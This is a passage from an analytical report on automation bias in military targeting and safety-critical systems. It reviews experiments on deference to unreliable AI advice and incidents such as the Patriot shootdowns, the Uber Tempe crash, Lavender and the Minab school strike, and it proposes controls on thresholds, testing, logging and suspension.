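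Skitka and Mosier attributed such errors to a mental shortcut, in which people accept the machine's cue to save the effort of looking for information. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argued that people who trust a system too much, knowingly or not, pay less attention to it and notice fewer of its faults than they would if they did the work by hand. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Parasuraman and Manzey also found that bias tends to increase when an aid recommends a specific action rather than only supporting the user's analysis.

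A review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even among people who had only one task, such as looking for cancer in scans or interpreting heart recordings. Divided attention is therefore not the whole explanation, and giving operators fewer tasks may not solve the problem.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, the operator never looks at the contrary evidence, as when someone approves the label "truck" without opening the full image. In the strong form, the operator looks at the evidence and follows the machine anyway, as when someone sees the red cross, thinks "ambulance" and still approves the label because the system has been right all week. A display that forces the operator to open the image might help with weak bias but would do little about strong bias.

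One example of weak bias comes from a study of 120 final-year medical students who used a simulated prescribing system. In simple cases, incorrect advice increased errors of omission by 33 per cent and errors of commission by 66 per cent, compared with no advice. This was partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

In an experiment cited as evidence of strong bias, Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, alone and with AI. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts abandoned their own assessment for a contradictory one from the AI. This improved the estimate in 29 cases and made it worse in 38, or about 7 per cent of all AI-assisted estimates.

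Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's actual reliability justifies, however unsure the user feels. This answers a possible objection that experts who doubt their own estimates are being reasonable when they defer to a good system. The answer is sound, but the pathology figures support it only weakly. Chance could easily produce a split of 38 to 29, so the experiment does not establish that deferring was a bad policy overall.

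### Three experiments with unreliable advice

Changing an answer after taking advice is often sensible. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a person and an aid make errors independently of each other. When they disagree:

chance that the aid is right = a(1 − p) / (a(1 − p) + p(1 − a))

Here a is the aid's accuracy and p is the person's. If the person is right 70 per cent of the time and the aid 90 per cent, the aid is right in 79 per cent of their disagreements, and the person should usually accept its answer. If the aid's answers are random, it is right in 30 per cent of disagreements. No participant in the three experiments below knew the aid's true accuracy.

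*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from partly obscured features such as its tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten test rounds. In most test rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave an answer that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their own. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested and trained.

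Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after receiving advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject are overconfident about it.

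These rates understate how persuasive the advice was. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it contradicted the participant's first answer only about half the time. If participants changed their answers only when the adviser disagreed, they did so in about 46 per cent of disagreements.

Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5. People who can barely do a task lose little by taking advice, so the study is better evidence of who can be persuaded than of who makes errors as a result.

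Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used a task that participants could do reasonably well alone. They tested 135 students, who worked with a humanlike robot or a projection of it, and 423 American adults online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. They answered, rated their confidence, heard the robot's opinion, answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

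To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of damage from drone strikes. The robot introduced itself as fallible. It disagreed with the participant in half the rounds, at random, and participants received no feedback on whether they were right.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
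| Kept their identification when the robot agreed | 99% | 98% |
| Reversed the decision to kill or spare when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |
| Accuracy before the advice | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The online adults ended up less accurate than a coin toss. They had rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, though they had no evidence for this. If it had been better, deferring to it would usually have been right.

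Participants were more likely to change their answer when they were unsure of it. Students who kept their answer after a disagreement had an average initial confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed it. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants changed 65 per cent of their answers when a machine disagreed through a text box, and 68 per cent when the humanlike robot disagreed. Making a weapon's interface look less human would therefore be a poor safeguard.

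In the third experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 future officers, all cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, in 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to identify it correctly.

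The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 per cent), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). Only about half the advice was wrong, so the rates are roughly twice as high in the rounds where this error was possible. The researchers estimated the rates in those rounds at 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

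The cadets also responded to how much confidence the description of the adviser expressed, though it contained no number. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing and training as for one still in testing, at 8.5 and 4.6 per cent. The public made almost no distinction. (The rates in the paper's summary statistics are about double those in its text, so the ratio is more reliable than the levels.)

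Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But adjusting trust to a description helps only if the description is true. In this experiment the advice was wrong equally often under both descriptions, so the cadets were trusting a label that carried no information. Officers who respond this way to a supplier's claim of extensive testing would be safer only if someone had checked the claim.

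The comparison also cannot establish that military training made the difference, and the researchers acknowledge this. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public, and the statistical adjustment may not remove all the effects of that gap. The academy selects its students, and the cadets took the survey three years later than the public, after chatbots had become common.

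### What laboratory tasks cannot show about combat

The advice in all three experiments was wrong about half the time, and no armed force would knowingly keep such an aid. A system in use might be right 99 times in 100. Lyell and Coiera found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies, so operators of such a system might catch a smaller share of its errors than the cadets did.

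None of the three experiments measured errors of omission, because participants always had a particular object to judge. Participants worked alone and could not move a sensor, call another unit or ask a colleague. A crew can do all three, but it also contends with noise, fatigue, rank and the fear of being hit. Holbrook and colleagues state that their task does not resemble real military identification.

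Fear could make operators check the machine more carefully or rely on it more, and these experiments cannot settle which. The closest evidence comes from the pathology study, in which experts under time pressure followed wrong advice no more often but made larger errors when they did. A developer should not use the cadets' 8 per cent as the expected error rate of a weapon's crew. The laboratory results are good evidence that human approval can fail often, so each system needs its own test.

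### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The official findings describe a wider failure than automation bias, though writers on that subject often cite these cases.

The Tornado was returning to an air base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March when a Patriot missile destroyed it, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the Patriot battery had wrongly identified the aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery's crew had followed their self-defence rules of engagement. The RAF's board of inquiry found several contributing causes, and Aviation Safety Network, an online accident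 database, also lists them.

Patriot used a set of criteria to classify an object as an anti-radiation missile, and such criteria work like a threshold. For example, a rule that accepts anything descending quickly towards the radar will catch missiles, but also some jets coming in to land nearby. The operator then sees "missile" and cannot tell how loosely the rule defines one.

The board also cited the Tornado's failed IFF equipment and Patriot's IFF procedures. Without a friendly reply, the operators lacked the one signal that could have quickly shown the classification was wrong. Coco, citing the ministry's summary, writes that they had about a minute to decide.

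The other factors included the rules of engagement, firing doctrine, crew training, aircraft routing and "autonomous" operation of the battery. "Autonomous" here means that the battery was working apart from the rest of the air-defence network, which leaves a crew with fewer people to ask. It does not mean that the weapon fired by itself.

Whether the operators showed automation bias depends on what evidence they could have used. Coco writes that they could have overridden the machine but trusted it, partly because of poor training. Citing earlier research on the two shootdowns, Jovchevski and colleagues write that operators followed the system's classification even though they had noticed that some displays were wrong, which would be strong automation bias. But in the Tornado case, even a sceptical operator would have had a track that matched the rule, no friendly IFF reply and about a minute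 to decide. Better criteria and working IFF would probably have done more to save the Tornado than a warning about overtrust.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), summarises the 2005 findings of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The board blamed the incidents on a chain of human and machine failures, and found Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software poorly suited to the mission. In some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement, so human approval did not stop the error.

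### Patriot and Aegis practice

The CSET study compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. The two have similar functions, including an automatic firing mode, but the Army and Navy have used them differently.

| | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Automatic engagement, the default in the Army's 2002 guidance | Decisions by the crew |
| Identification | The crew often relied on the system's classification | Several qualified sailors take part |
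| Training | Critics described it as rote drills | Manuals warned that equipment such as IFF could fail |
| Fatal errors discussed in the study | Two friendly aircraft in 2003 | An Iranian airliner in 1988 |

The Army had this preference because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged operators to trust it. Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's doctrine and training can create automation bias in how a system is used, but that favouring human decisions can also fail.

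The comparison supports their point that a list of a system's modes does not show how people will use it. It is much weaker evidence that one service's approach is safer, because the two systems defend against different threats in different places, and a handful of accidents over several decades is too few to compare accident rates.

A 1991 Navy training manual warned crews that IFF equipment might malfunction, and advised them to send aircraft to look at a contact that did not reply. But if time was short, it told them to assume "that the contact is an enemy". A sailor trained this way would learn to distrust the equipment but still treat a missing reply as grounds to fire.

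A month after the CSET study appeared, the crew of the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg fired on two American jets. The Navy's emphasis on human decisions did not prevent that error, so copying Navy practice might not have prevented the Army's 2003 shootdowns either.

### When people reject good advice or err without it

In 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, its crew had received warnings of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. According to the CSET study, the crew reported a descending military aircraft even though Aegis correctly showed a climbing civilian one.

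Researchers disagree slightly on why the crew did not act on the correct reading on their screen. The crew did not seem to recognise the information, according to the CSET study, but the West Point paper, which shares an author with that study and cites it, says they rejected it. The difference matters for prevention because a crew that never took in the reading needed a clearer display or someone to repeat the check, while a crew that disbelieved it needed more trust in the system. In the second case, training the crew to be more suspicious of automation could have made the problem worse.

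Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject good advice from software. Earlier research cited by Jovchevski and colleagues found that people who see an algorithm make mistakes may avoid it even when it outperforms human judgement. The West Point paper reports aversion rates of about 44 per cent for cadets and 45 per cent for the public, far above its rates of automation bias. Those figures are hard to believe, because only about half the advice was correct, and participants would have had to reject about nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer and there was nothing to change.

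Aversion is still a risk for a reject option, because an operator who has seen many false alarms may dismiss a correct warning that an object is unfamiliar. People can also misidentify aircraft without advice from AI. The US jets shot down over Kuwait in March 2026 may be an example, but accounts differ. Until an inquiry establishes who or what identified the jets, a reviewer should not cite the incident as evidence for or against automation.

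### Measuring the share of errors that operators catch

The basic measure is simple:

catch rate = machine errors that operators correct / machine errors in the cases they review

Testers should calculate the share of the machine's errors that operators catch, separately for wrong labels and for missing alerts. They also need to know how often operators overturn correct answers, since someone who rejects everything catches every wrong label. A second group of operators should judge the same cases without the machine. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether an uncaught error resulted from the machine's influence or from a difficult image.

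Suppose testers prepare 400 cases in which the machine makes 60 errors:

| What the machine does | Cases | Operators right with the machine | Operators right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels a non-target as a target | 30 | 18 (60%) | 24 (80%) |
| Misses a target and gives no alert | 30 | 9 (30%) | 21 (70%) |
| Correctly labels a target | 100 | 95 (95%) | 75 (75%) |
| Correctly gives no alert | 240 | 236 (98%) | 216 (90%) |
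| All cases | 400 | 358 (90%) | 336 (84%) |

The machine raises overall accuracy from 84 to 90 per cent, and a developer could truthfully advertise the improvement. But operators who use it approve 12 of the 30 non-targets that it labels as targets, compared with the six they would have approved alone. They also overlook 12 more of the targets that the machine misses than they would have alone. A report that gave only overall accuracy would not show either effect.

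The test should use errors that the system really made, such as ambulances that it scored as trucks. If testers invent errors by labeling pictures of bicycles "tank", operators will catch nearly all of them and the testers will learn nothing about the hard cases. The pace, screen and workload should match those of the mission. Errors should also be as rare as is practical, because people who see one in every seven cases will be more alert than people who see one a week.

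When errors are rare, testers need a long test to collect enough of them. If operators catch 18 of 30 wrong labels, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 41 to 77 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that operators catch at least 95 per cent of wrong labels, operators would have to catch all of 59 independent errors. Errors that the same operator reviews are not fully independent. If ten operators each review six errors and the correlation between one operator's results is 0.2, the 60 errors are equivalent to only 30 independent trials.

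The reviewer can then check any claim that human approval makes up for a loose threshold. In the earlier road example, the strict threshold produced 10 wrong declarations and the loose one 99. If operators caught 60 per cent of these, they would let through four under the strict threshold and about 40 under the loose one. The second number would probably be higher, because operators work more slowly and less accurately under a heavier load.

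For a civil system, a catch rate also shows whether the person intervenes, which is more than the awareness duty in Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires.

### Testing the remedies

Asking people to judge before they see the AI's advice makes them form a view of their own. Holbrook and colleagues recommend testing this for life-or-death decisions. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals, in which measures that made people think more analytically reduced overtrust in AI. In their own experiment, participants always judged first and still deferred to the AI in most disagreements, which shows that judging first is not enough. The experiment cannot show whether it helped, because no group saw the advice first.

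A stronger version would stop the attack whenever the operator's first judgement differs from the machine's, instead of letting the operator switch. With the numbers in the table, this would cut wrongly approved attacks from 12 to six out of 30, but raise the number of correctly labelled targets rejected from five to 25 out of 100. Commanders might accept the extra rejections on a road that ambulances use, but not on a ship under missile attack. Even where they don't adopt the rule, recording the first judgement lets investigators see when an operator switched to match the machine.

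**Training on failures.** Telling people that a system can fail does not seem to achieve much. Pilots in early studies overtrusted automated aids they knew could fail, and Holbrook's robot told every participant that it could make mistakes. In a 2002 study cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, people even trusted an aid more after learning why it might err, although they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

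Exposing operators to the system's failures looks more promising, because Lyell and Coiera found that people make fewer errors with an aid whose accuracy varies. Trainers could have operators work through real cases in which the system confidently mislabelled an ambulance. They could also include cases in which it correctly flagged an object that looked harmless, so that operators don't learn to reject everything. A reviewer should ask how often operators caught the system's errors before the course, after it, and again some months later.

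Supervisors can plant known errors in an operator's ordinary work. This keeps errors from becoming so rare that operators stop looking for them, and it continuously measures how often operators catch them. None of the three experiments tested this. Planted cases need a technical barrier that prevents an approval from reaching a real weapon, and operators must never be able to dismiss a real warning as "probably a test". For a system that can fire, supervisors should therefore plant errors only in simulators or recorded footage, between missions. The planted cases should include targets that the software failed to flag, because wrong labels alone would not measure whether operators notice what the software misses.

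**A second reviewer.** If each of two people misses a share m of the machine's errors, the share that both miss is:

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where r is the correlation between their errors. With m at 40 per cent, they would jointly miss 16 per cent of errors if they were independent, but 28 per cent if r were 0.5. Two people who see the same wrong label, use the same poor image and have had the same training are likely to make the same mistakes. Coco warns that if automation bias is widespread in a crew, nobody in it may recognise an error. Rank can have a similar effect when a junior sailor hesitates to contradict an officer.

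The second person should therefore judge the original image without seeing the machine's label or the first person's answer, and either person should be able to stop the attack. Testers can estimate r by giving both people the same set of machine errors. If the second person catches almost nothing that the first missed, the developer should not count that person as a separate safeguard.

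## Controlling the threshold once the system is in use

Reviewers approve a threshold based on tests of one software version and one set of sensors, in the traffic of one place and season. If the scores later change, a different share of ambulances will pass the same threshold. People also change the threshold, usually because the system raises too many alarms or finds too few targets.

### How an approved threshold goes out of date

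Suppose the road camera's scores in summer tests average 10 for trucks and 4 for other vehicles, with each set normally distributed and a standard deviation of 2. The reviewers approve a threshold of 8.7. Snow then lowers every score by 2. Commanders see half the trucks disappear from their screens, so they have the threshold lowered by 2 as well.

| Situation | Threshold | Trucks accepted | Other vehicles accepted |
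|---|---|---|---|
| Summer tests | 8.7 | 74% | 0.9% |
| Snow, same threshold | 8.7 | 36% | 0.04% |
| Snow, lowered threshold | 6.7 | 74% | 0.9% |
| Snow melts, threshold still low | 6.7 | 95% | 9% |

Lowering the threshold in the snow was defensible because it restored the tested rates. But if nobody raises it again in spring, the system will accept other vehicles at more than nine times the approved rate. It will also find more trucks than ever, so its users may think it has improved.

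A new camera, dirt on the lens or a change in image compression can shift scores in the same way. Retraining the network can change the scale of the scores, so that 8.7 is no longer a strict threshold. New objects can cause errors without shifting the scores of familiar ones, for example when a relief convoy includes vehicles that were not in the tests. Declarations also become less reliable as targets become rarer, as in the earlier road example.

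People tend to push for changes to the threshold in response to the errors they see most often. Operators deal with false alarms every day, and commanders notice when a target list is short. A false engagement may not happen for months, and people may not recognise it as one when it does.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the car's decisions from its logs. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is a rare public record of how a system handled an object of uncertain identity from moment to moment.

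The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown and served as a reject option. Its designers had it treat unknown objects as stationary, and as obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
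| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; a one-second delay begins |
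| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the car begins to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | | Impact at about 63 km/h |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors tracked Herzberg throughout, but each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go. It therefore kept treating a person walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement. Tracking the object's motion regardless of its label would have revealed the danger without the software having to identify the object.

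The software had a pedestrian label but never applied it to her. Even that label might not have been enough, because the software assigned pedestrians a goal, such as crossing, only near a crosswalk. Away from crosswalks, it could predict a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. The system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the NTSB findings quoted by Fortune (2019). A reviewer who checked only that "pedestrian" was among the known classes would have missed this limitation.

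When Uber's software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. Uber used the delay to deal with false alarms, telling investigators that it was worried about extreme manoeuvres in response to hazards that did not exist. The delay worked like a stricter threshold for braking, since a hazard had to persist for a second before the software could brake for it. The design relied on the operator during that second but did not alert her when the delay began.

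Most of the lost time came before the delay, although the delay attracted attention after the crash. A rough calculation from the NTSB's speed data and the software's braking limits suggests that braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed only from 63 to about 56 km/h. At 2.6 seconds before impact, when the software first labelled Herzberg a bicycle, the car was about 50 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop. Removing the delay without fixing the labels and path predictions would probably not have saved her.

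The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and back up about one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risk, weak oversight of operators, and failure to guard against automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes with supervising a machine that usually works.

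Uber had made that loss of attention more likely to be fatal by cutting the crew from two operators to one and disabling the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during tests. A camera filmed the operator, but the company rarely reviewed such footage. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and the Volvo systems, monitored operators' attention in real time, and changed the software to keep an object's movement history when its label changed. Uber told the NTSB that, by its own estimate, the new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

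### Lavender's reported cut-off

Lavender, an Israeli military system, reportedly rated people instead of images. In *Lavender*, an investigation for +972 Magazine based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, Abraham (2024) reported that the system had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said it used surveillance data to rate almost everyone there from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

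Ratings become a target list only when someone chooses a cut-off. One officer said the list peaked at 37,000 names, but that the number changed depending on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, the list included police and civil defence workers. The officers also described pressure to produce more targets, and said that on days when too few people had a high enough rating, attacks were carried out at a lower threshold.

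The officers said the army checked a few hundred names by hand early in the war, found that about 90 per cent were connected to Hamas, and then approved wide use of the list. The reported error rate of about 10 per cent could apply only to the cut-off in force at the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a list of 1,000 people contains 100 errors. If a lower cut-off adds 500 people and 40 per cent of them are errors, the list now has 300 errors among 1,500 people, or 20 per cent. Quoting the original 10 per cent would then understate the error rate by half.

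One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male, and described people in his position as a "rubber stamp". That check can catch a woman on the list but not a man the system has wrongly marked. The officers said such men included relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. The officers' approval would have added almost no protection against the errors caused by lowering the cut-off.

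The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people who could be attacked, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

No public document or test data has settled the dispute. The claims about the ratings, the moving cut-off, the error rate and the review time all come from anonymous testimony. Even if the officers described the 10 per cent check accurately, their accounts do not establish how the army chose the sample, what evidence counted as a connection to Hamas, or how many people died because of a wrong rating. According to Fortune (2024), +972 shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, which also published them, so the two reports rely on the same witnesses.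 The case is reasonable grounds for asking who can move a cut-off, but it is weak evidence for any particular error rate.

### The Minab school and the outdated record

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a report from the news agency EFE, lists the dead as 120 pupils, 26 staff members, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Other counts put the number of children killed at 123 or more.

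The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 the school had its own entrances and was walled off from the base, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes images from December 2025 in which people are visible in front of the building. The school also had a website.

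The American targeting record still listed the site as a military facility. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noted changes there in 2019, but in a tool not connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the record. The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it was probably taken after the walls went up, so its age alone does not explain the mistake.

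A stricter image threshold would not have prevented this error. The missiles flew to coordinates that planners had chosen in advance, and the building was where the record placed it. Software that labelled it "building" with a score of 0.99 would have been right. But the building's use had changed, and the planners had relied on the record for that information. Comparing old and new images might have revealed the change, but that is a different check from measuring how well an image fits a known class.

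#### What officials have established

The Pentagon has not published its findings. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a command investigation in March, led by a general from outside Central Command (Centcom), which conducted the campaign. In testimony to the House of Representatives in May, Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, linked the impact to an American attack, ABC Color reports. By late November, the US government had not formally accepted responsibility.

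The most detailed public finding by an official body comes from a United Nations fact-finding mission, which reported in September. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* quotes the mission as finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission also concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, a duty set out in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. A fact-finding report is not a court judgment. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the White House responded by attacking the UN Human Rights Council's record and saying Iran was the only party to have committed war crimes.

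Advisers to Hegseth planned to hold the Pentagon's report on the Iran school strike until after the November midterm elections, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon's official statement was that the investigation was continuing. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would require it to give lawmakers the report.

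#### What remains disputed about AI

The main account of the internal investigation comes from anonymous officials in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They said the site entered Maven, the military's targeting software, with its old classification, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but the officials did not know why they expected this. With more than 1,000 targets to hit in 24 hours, software did in minutes much of the target-list work that had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts.

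Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. Former military officials and others told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the fault lay with the people who compiled and reviewed the target lists. They thought software that searched public information might have found the school.

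These accounts are compatible. People can create a wrong record, and others can then trust software to catch the error when nobody designed the software to do that. The public evidence does not show that AI misidentified the school or that Maven's recommendation was decisive. But it does give reviewers a reason to ask users, as well as developers, what they believe the software checks. After the strike, Palantir reportedly added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

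The officials also blamed cuts to the teams that try to prevent civilian harm. Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist from these teams reviewed the site. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and the officials could not tell whether one would have caught the error.

### Who may change the threshold

Operators under pressure should be able to make a system stricter immediately, but not looser. Loosening a threshold for engagement should require approval from the commander who accepted the original limit on false engagements, with advice from a lawyer and from a tester who does not report to the team that wants more targets. If a ship's crew may need a looser setting during an attack, the commander can approve it in advance and have the software restore the stricter setting after a fixed time.

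The approval should state the limit in terms of results as well as the setting. An update can change the scale of the scores and make "threshold 8.7" meaningless, but testers can still check a limit such as "no more than 1 in 1,000 ambulances accepted, in summer and in snow". It should also cover settings that act like thresholds, including the number of images that must agree, the length of any delay, the definition of each class, and what happens when the data link fails. A rule that covered only the confidence score would not have applied to Uber's one-second delay.

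### Retesting after each change

Testers can begin by running the same recordings through the old and new versions and listing every object whose result changed. Comparing only the totals can miss important changes. If an update starts accepting 20 ambulances and stops accepting 20 buses, the number of false acceptances stays the same, even though a reviewer may have approved the system because of its results with ambulances.

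Testers cannot test a new camera by replaying old recordings, because the old camera made them. They need to drive reference vehicles past the new camera in the conditions of the mission. As in the original test, they also need to test each change that could loosen the system on non-targets that the developer has not seen, with enough of them to support the approved limit.

### Logs of scores and overrides

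The NTSB could time the label changes to a tenth of a second because the car had recorded them. A targeting system should record at least as much for every object it considers:

- the original image and all raw scores, including those for rejected objects;
- the threshold, software version and sensor status at that moment;
- the operator's own judgement, any override, and the time taken;
- the source and date of any record used to identify the target;
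- every change to a setting, with the name of the person who approved it and the reason.

Logs of rejected objects take up the most storage, and developers will be tempted to discard them. Without these logs, nobody can count missed targets or work out what a different threshold would have done. Someone also has to read the logs. Uber had footage that could have revealed distracted operators before the crash but seldom looked at it. A reviewer should therefore ask when the logs were last audited and what changed as a result.

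### Alerts when the rejection rate shifts

A sudden change in the share of objects that a system rejects is a cheap warning that the scores have moved. A common method is to set an alert at three standard deviations from the normal number of acceptances:

alert limits = expected acceptances ± 3 × √(expected acceptances)

This form suits a system that accepts only a small share of the objects it evaluates. In the earlier road example, the strict threshold accepted 80 of 10,000 objects, so the limits are about 53 and 107. If snow cut the number of real targets accepted from 70 to 35, the total would fall to about 45 and trigger the alert.

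The same alert can miss a much more dangerous change. Suppose the system begins to wrongly accept 3 per cent of unfamiliar objects instead of 1 per cent. It would then attack 27 of them instead of 9, but total acceptances would rise only from 80 to 98, which is within the limits and would not trigger an alert.

Checking a sample of the accepted objects would reveal far more. The share of wrong declarations would have risen from about 12 to 29 per cent, so auditors who checked 50 declarations would expect to find about 14 errors instead of six. For a weapon, the audit must be done before any engagement, by running the software on live or recorded traffic with no weapon connected. The auditors need information that the classifier did not have, such as a closer photograph or a report from the ground, or they may repeat its mistakes.

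Running a fixed set of test images each time the system starts can catch a corrupted file or an unapproved update. Operators can catch sensor faults by regularly pointing the camera at a reference object. Alerts should be separate for each class and location, because a fall in rejections on one road can cancel out a rise on another in the combined total.

### Expiry dates for reference data

Records also become unreliable with age, and developers can estimate how quickly. If a share h of sites changes use each year, the share of records that are still right after t years is:

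share still right = (1 − h)^t

If 2 per cent of records went out of date each year (an invented rate), about 13 per cent of seven-year-old records would be wrong, or about 130 sites in a list of 1,000. To keep the share of outdated records below 1 per cent at that rate, staff would have to renew each record about every six months. Places near schools, hospitals or growing towns probably change faster and need shorter limits.

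The software should treat an expired record like an "unknown" result and remove the site from the target list until someone verifies it again. Renewal must require new evidence. At Minab, reviewers reportedly looked at the building several times without changing its entry. If the system had let them extend the date with one click, an old error would have looked recent. The person renewing a record should have to attach a current image, search the other intelligence databases for conflicting notes, and check public sources such as maps and school websites.

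This would be expensive for a military with very large target lists, and it could remove some valid targets at the start of a war. Commanders could start with the most urgent sites. But if a list is too long to keep current, nobody could verify it in the last days before an attack either.

### When to suspend use

Commanders find it easier to suspend a system if they agreed on the conditions before they came to depend on it. Reasonable conditions include:

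- a suspected false engagement, or an engagement that nobody can explain from the logs;
- a failed reference test, or an alert whose cause remains unknown after a set time;
- identification equipment that has failed or whose status is unclear;
- more referrals than operators can review at the tested pace;
- operators who catch fewer of the system's errors than the approval assumed;
- any change to software, sensors or area of use that nobody has tested.

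Suspension can be partial. A weapon can be stopped from engaging but still send images to operators, and a decision-support system can show objects without proposing them as targets. A ship under attack may need another defence ready before the suspension starts. Any operator should be able to start a suspension, but only the person who approved the threshold should be able to end it, after seeing evidence that the cause is gone.

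### Which controls the law requires

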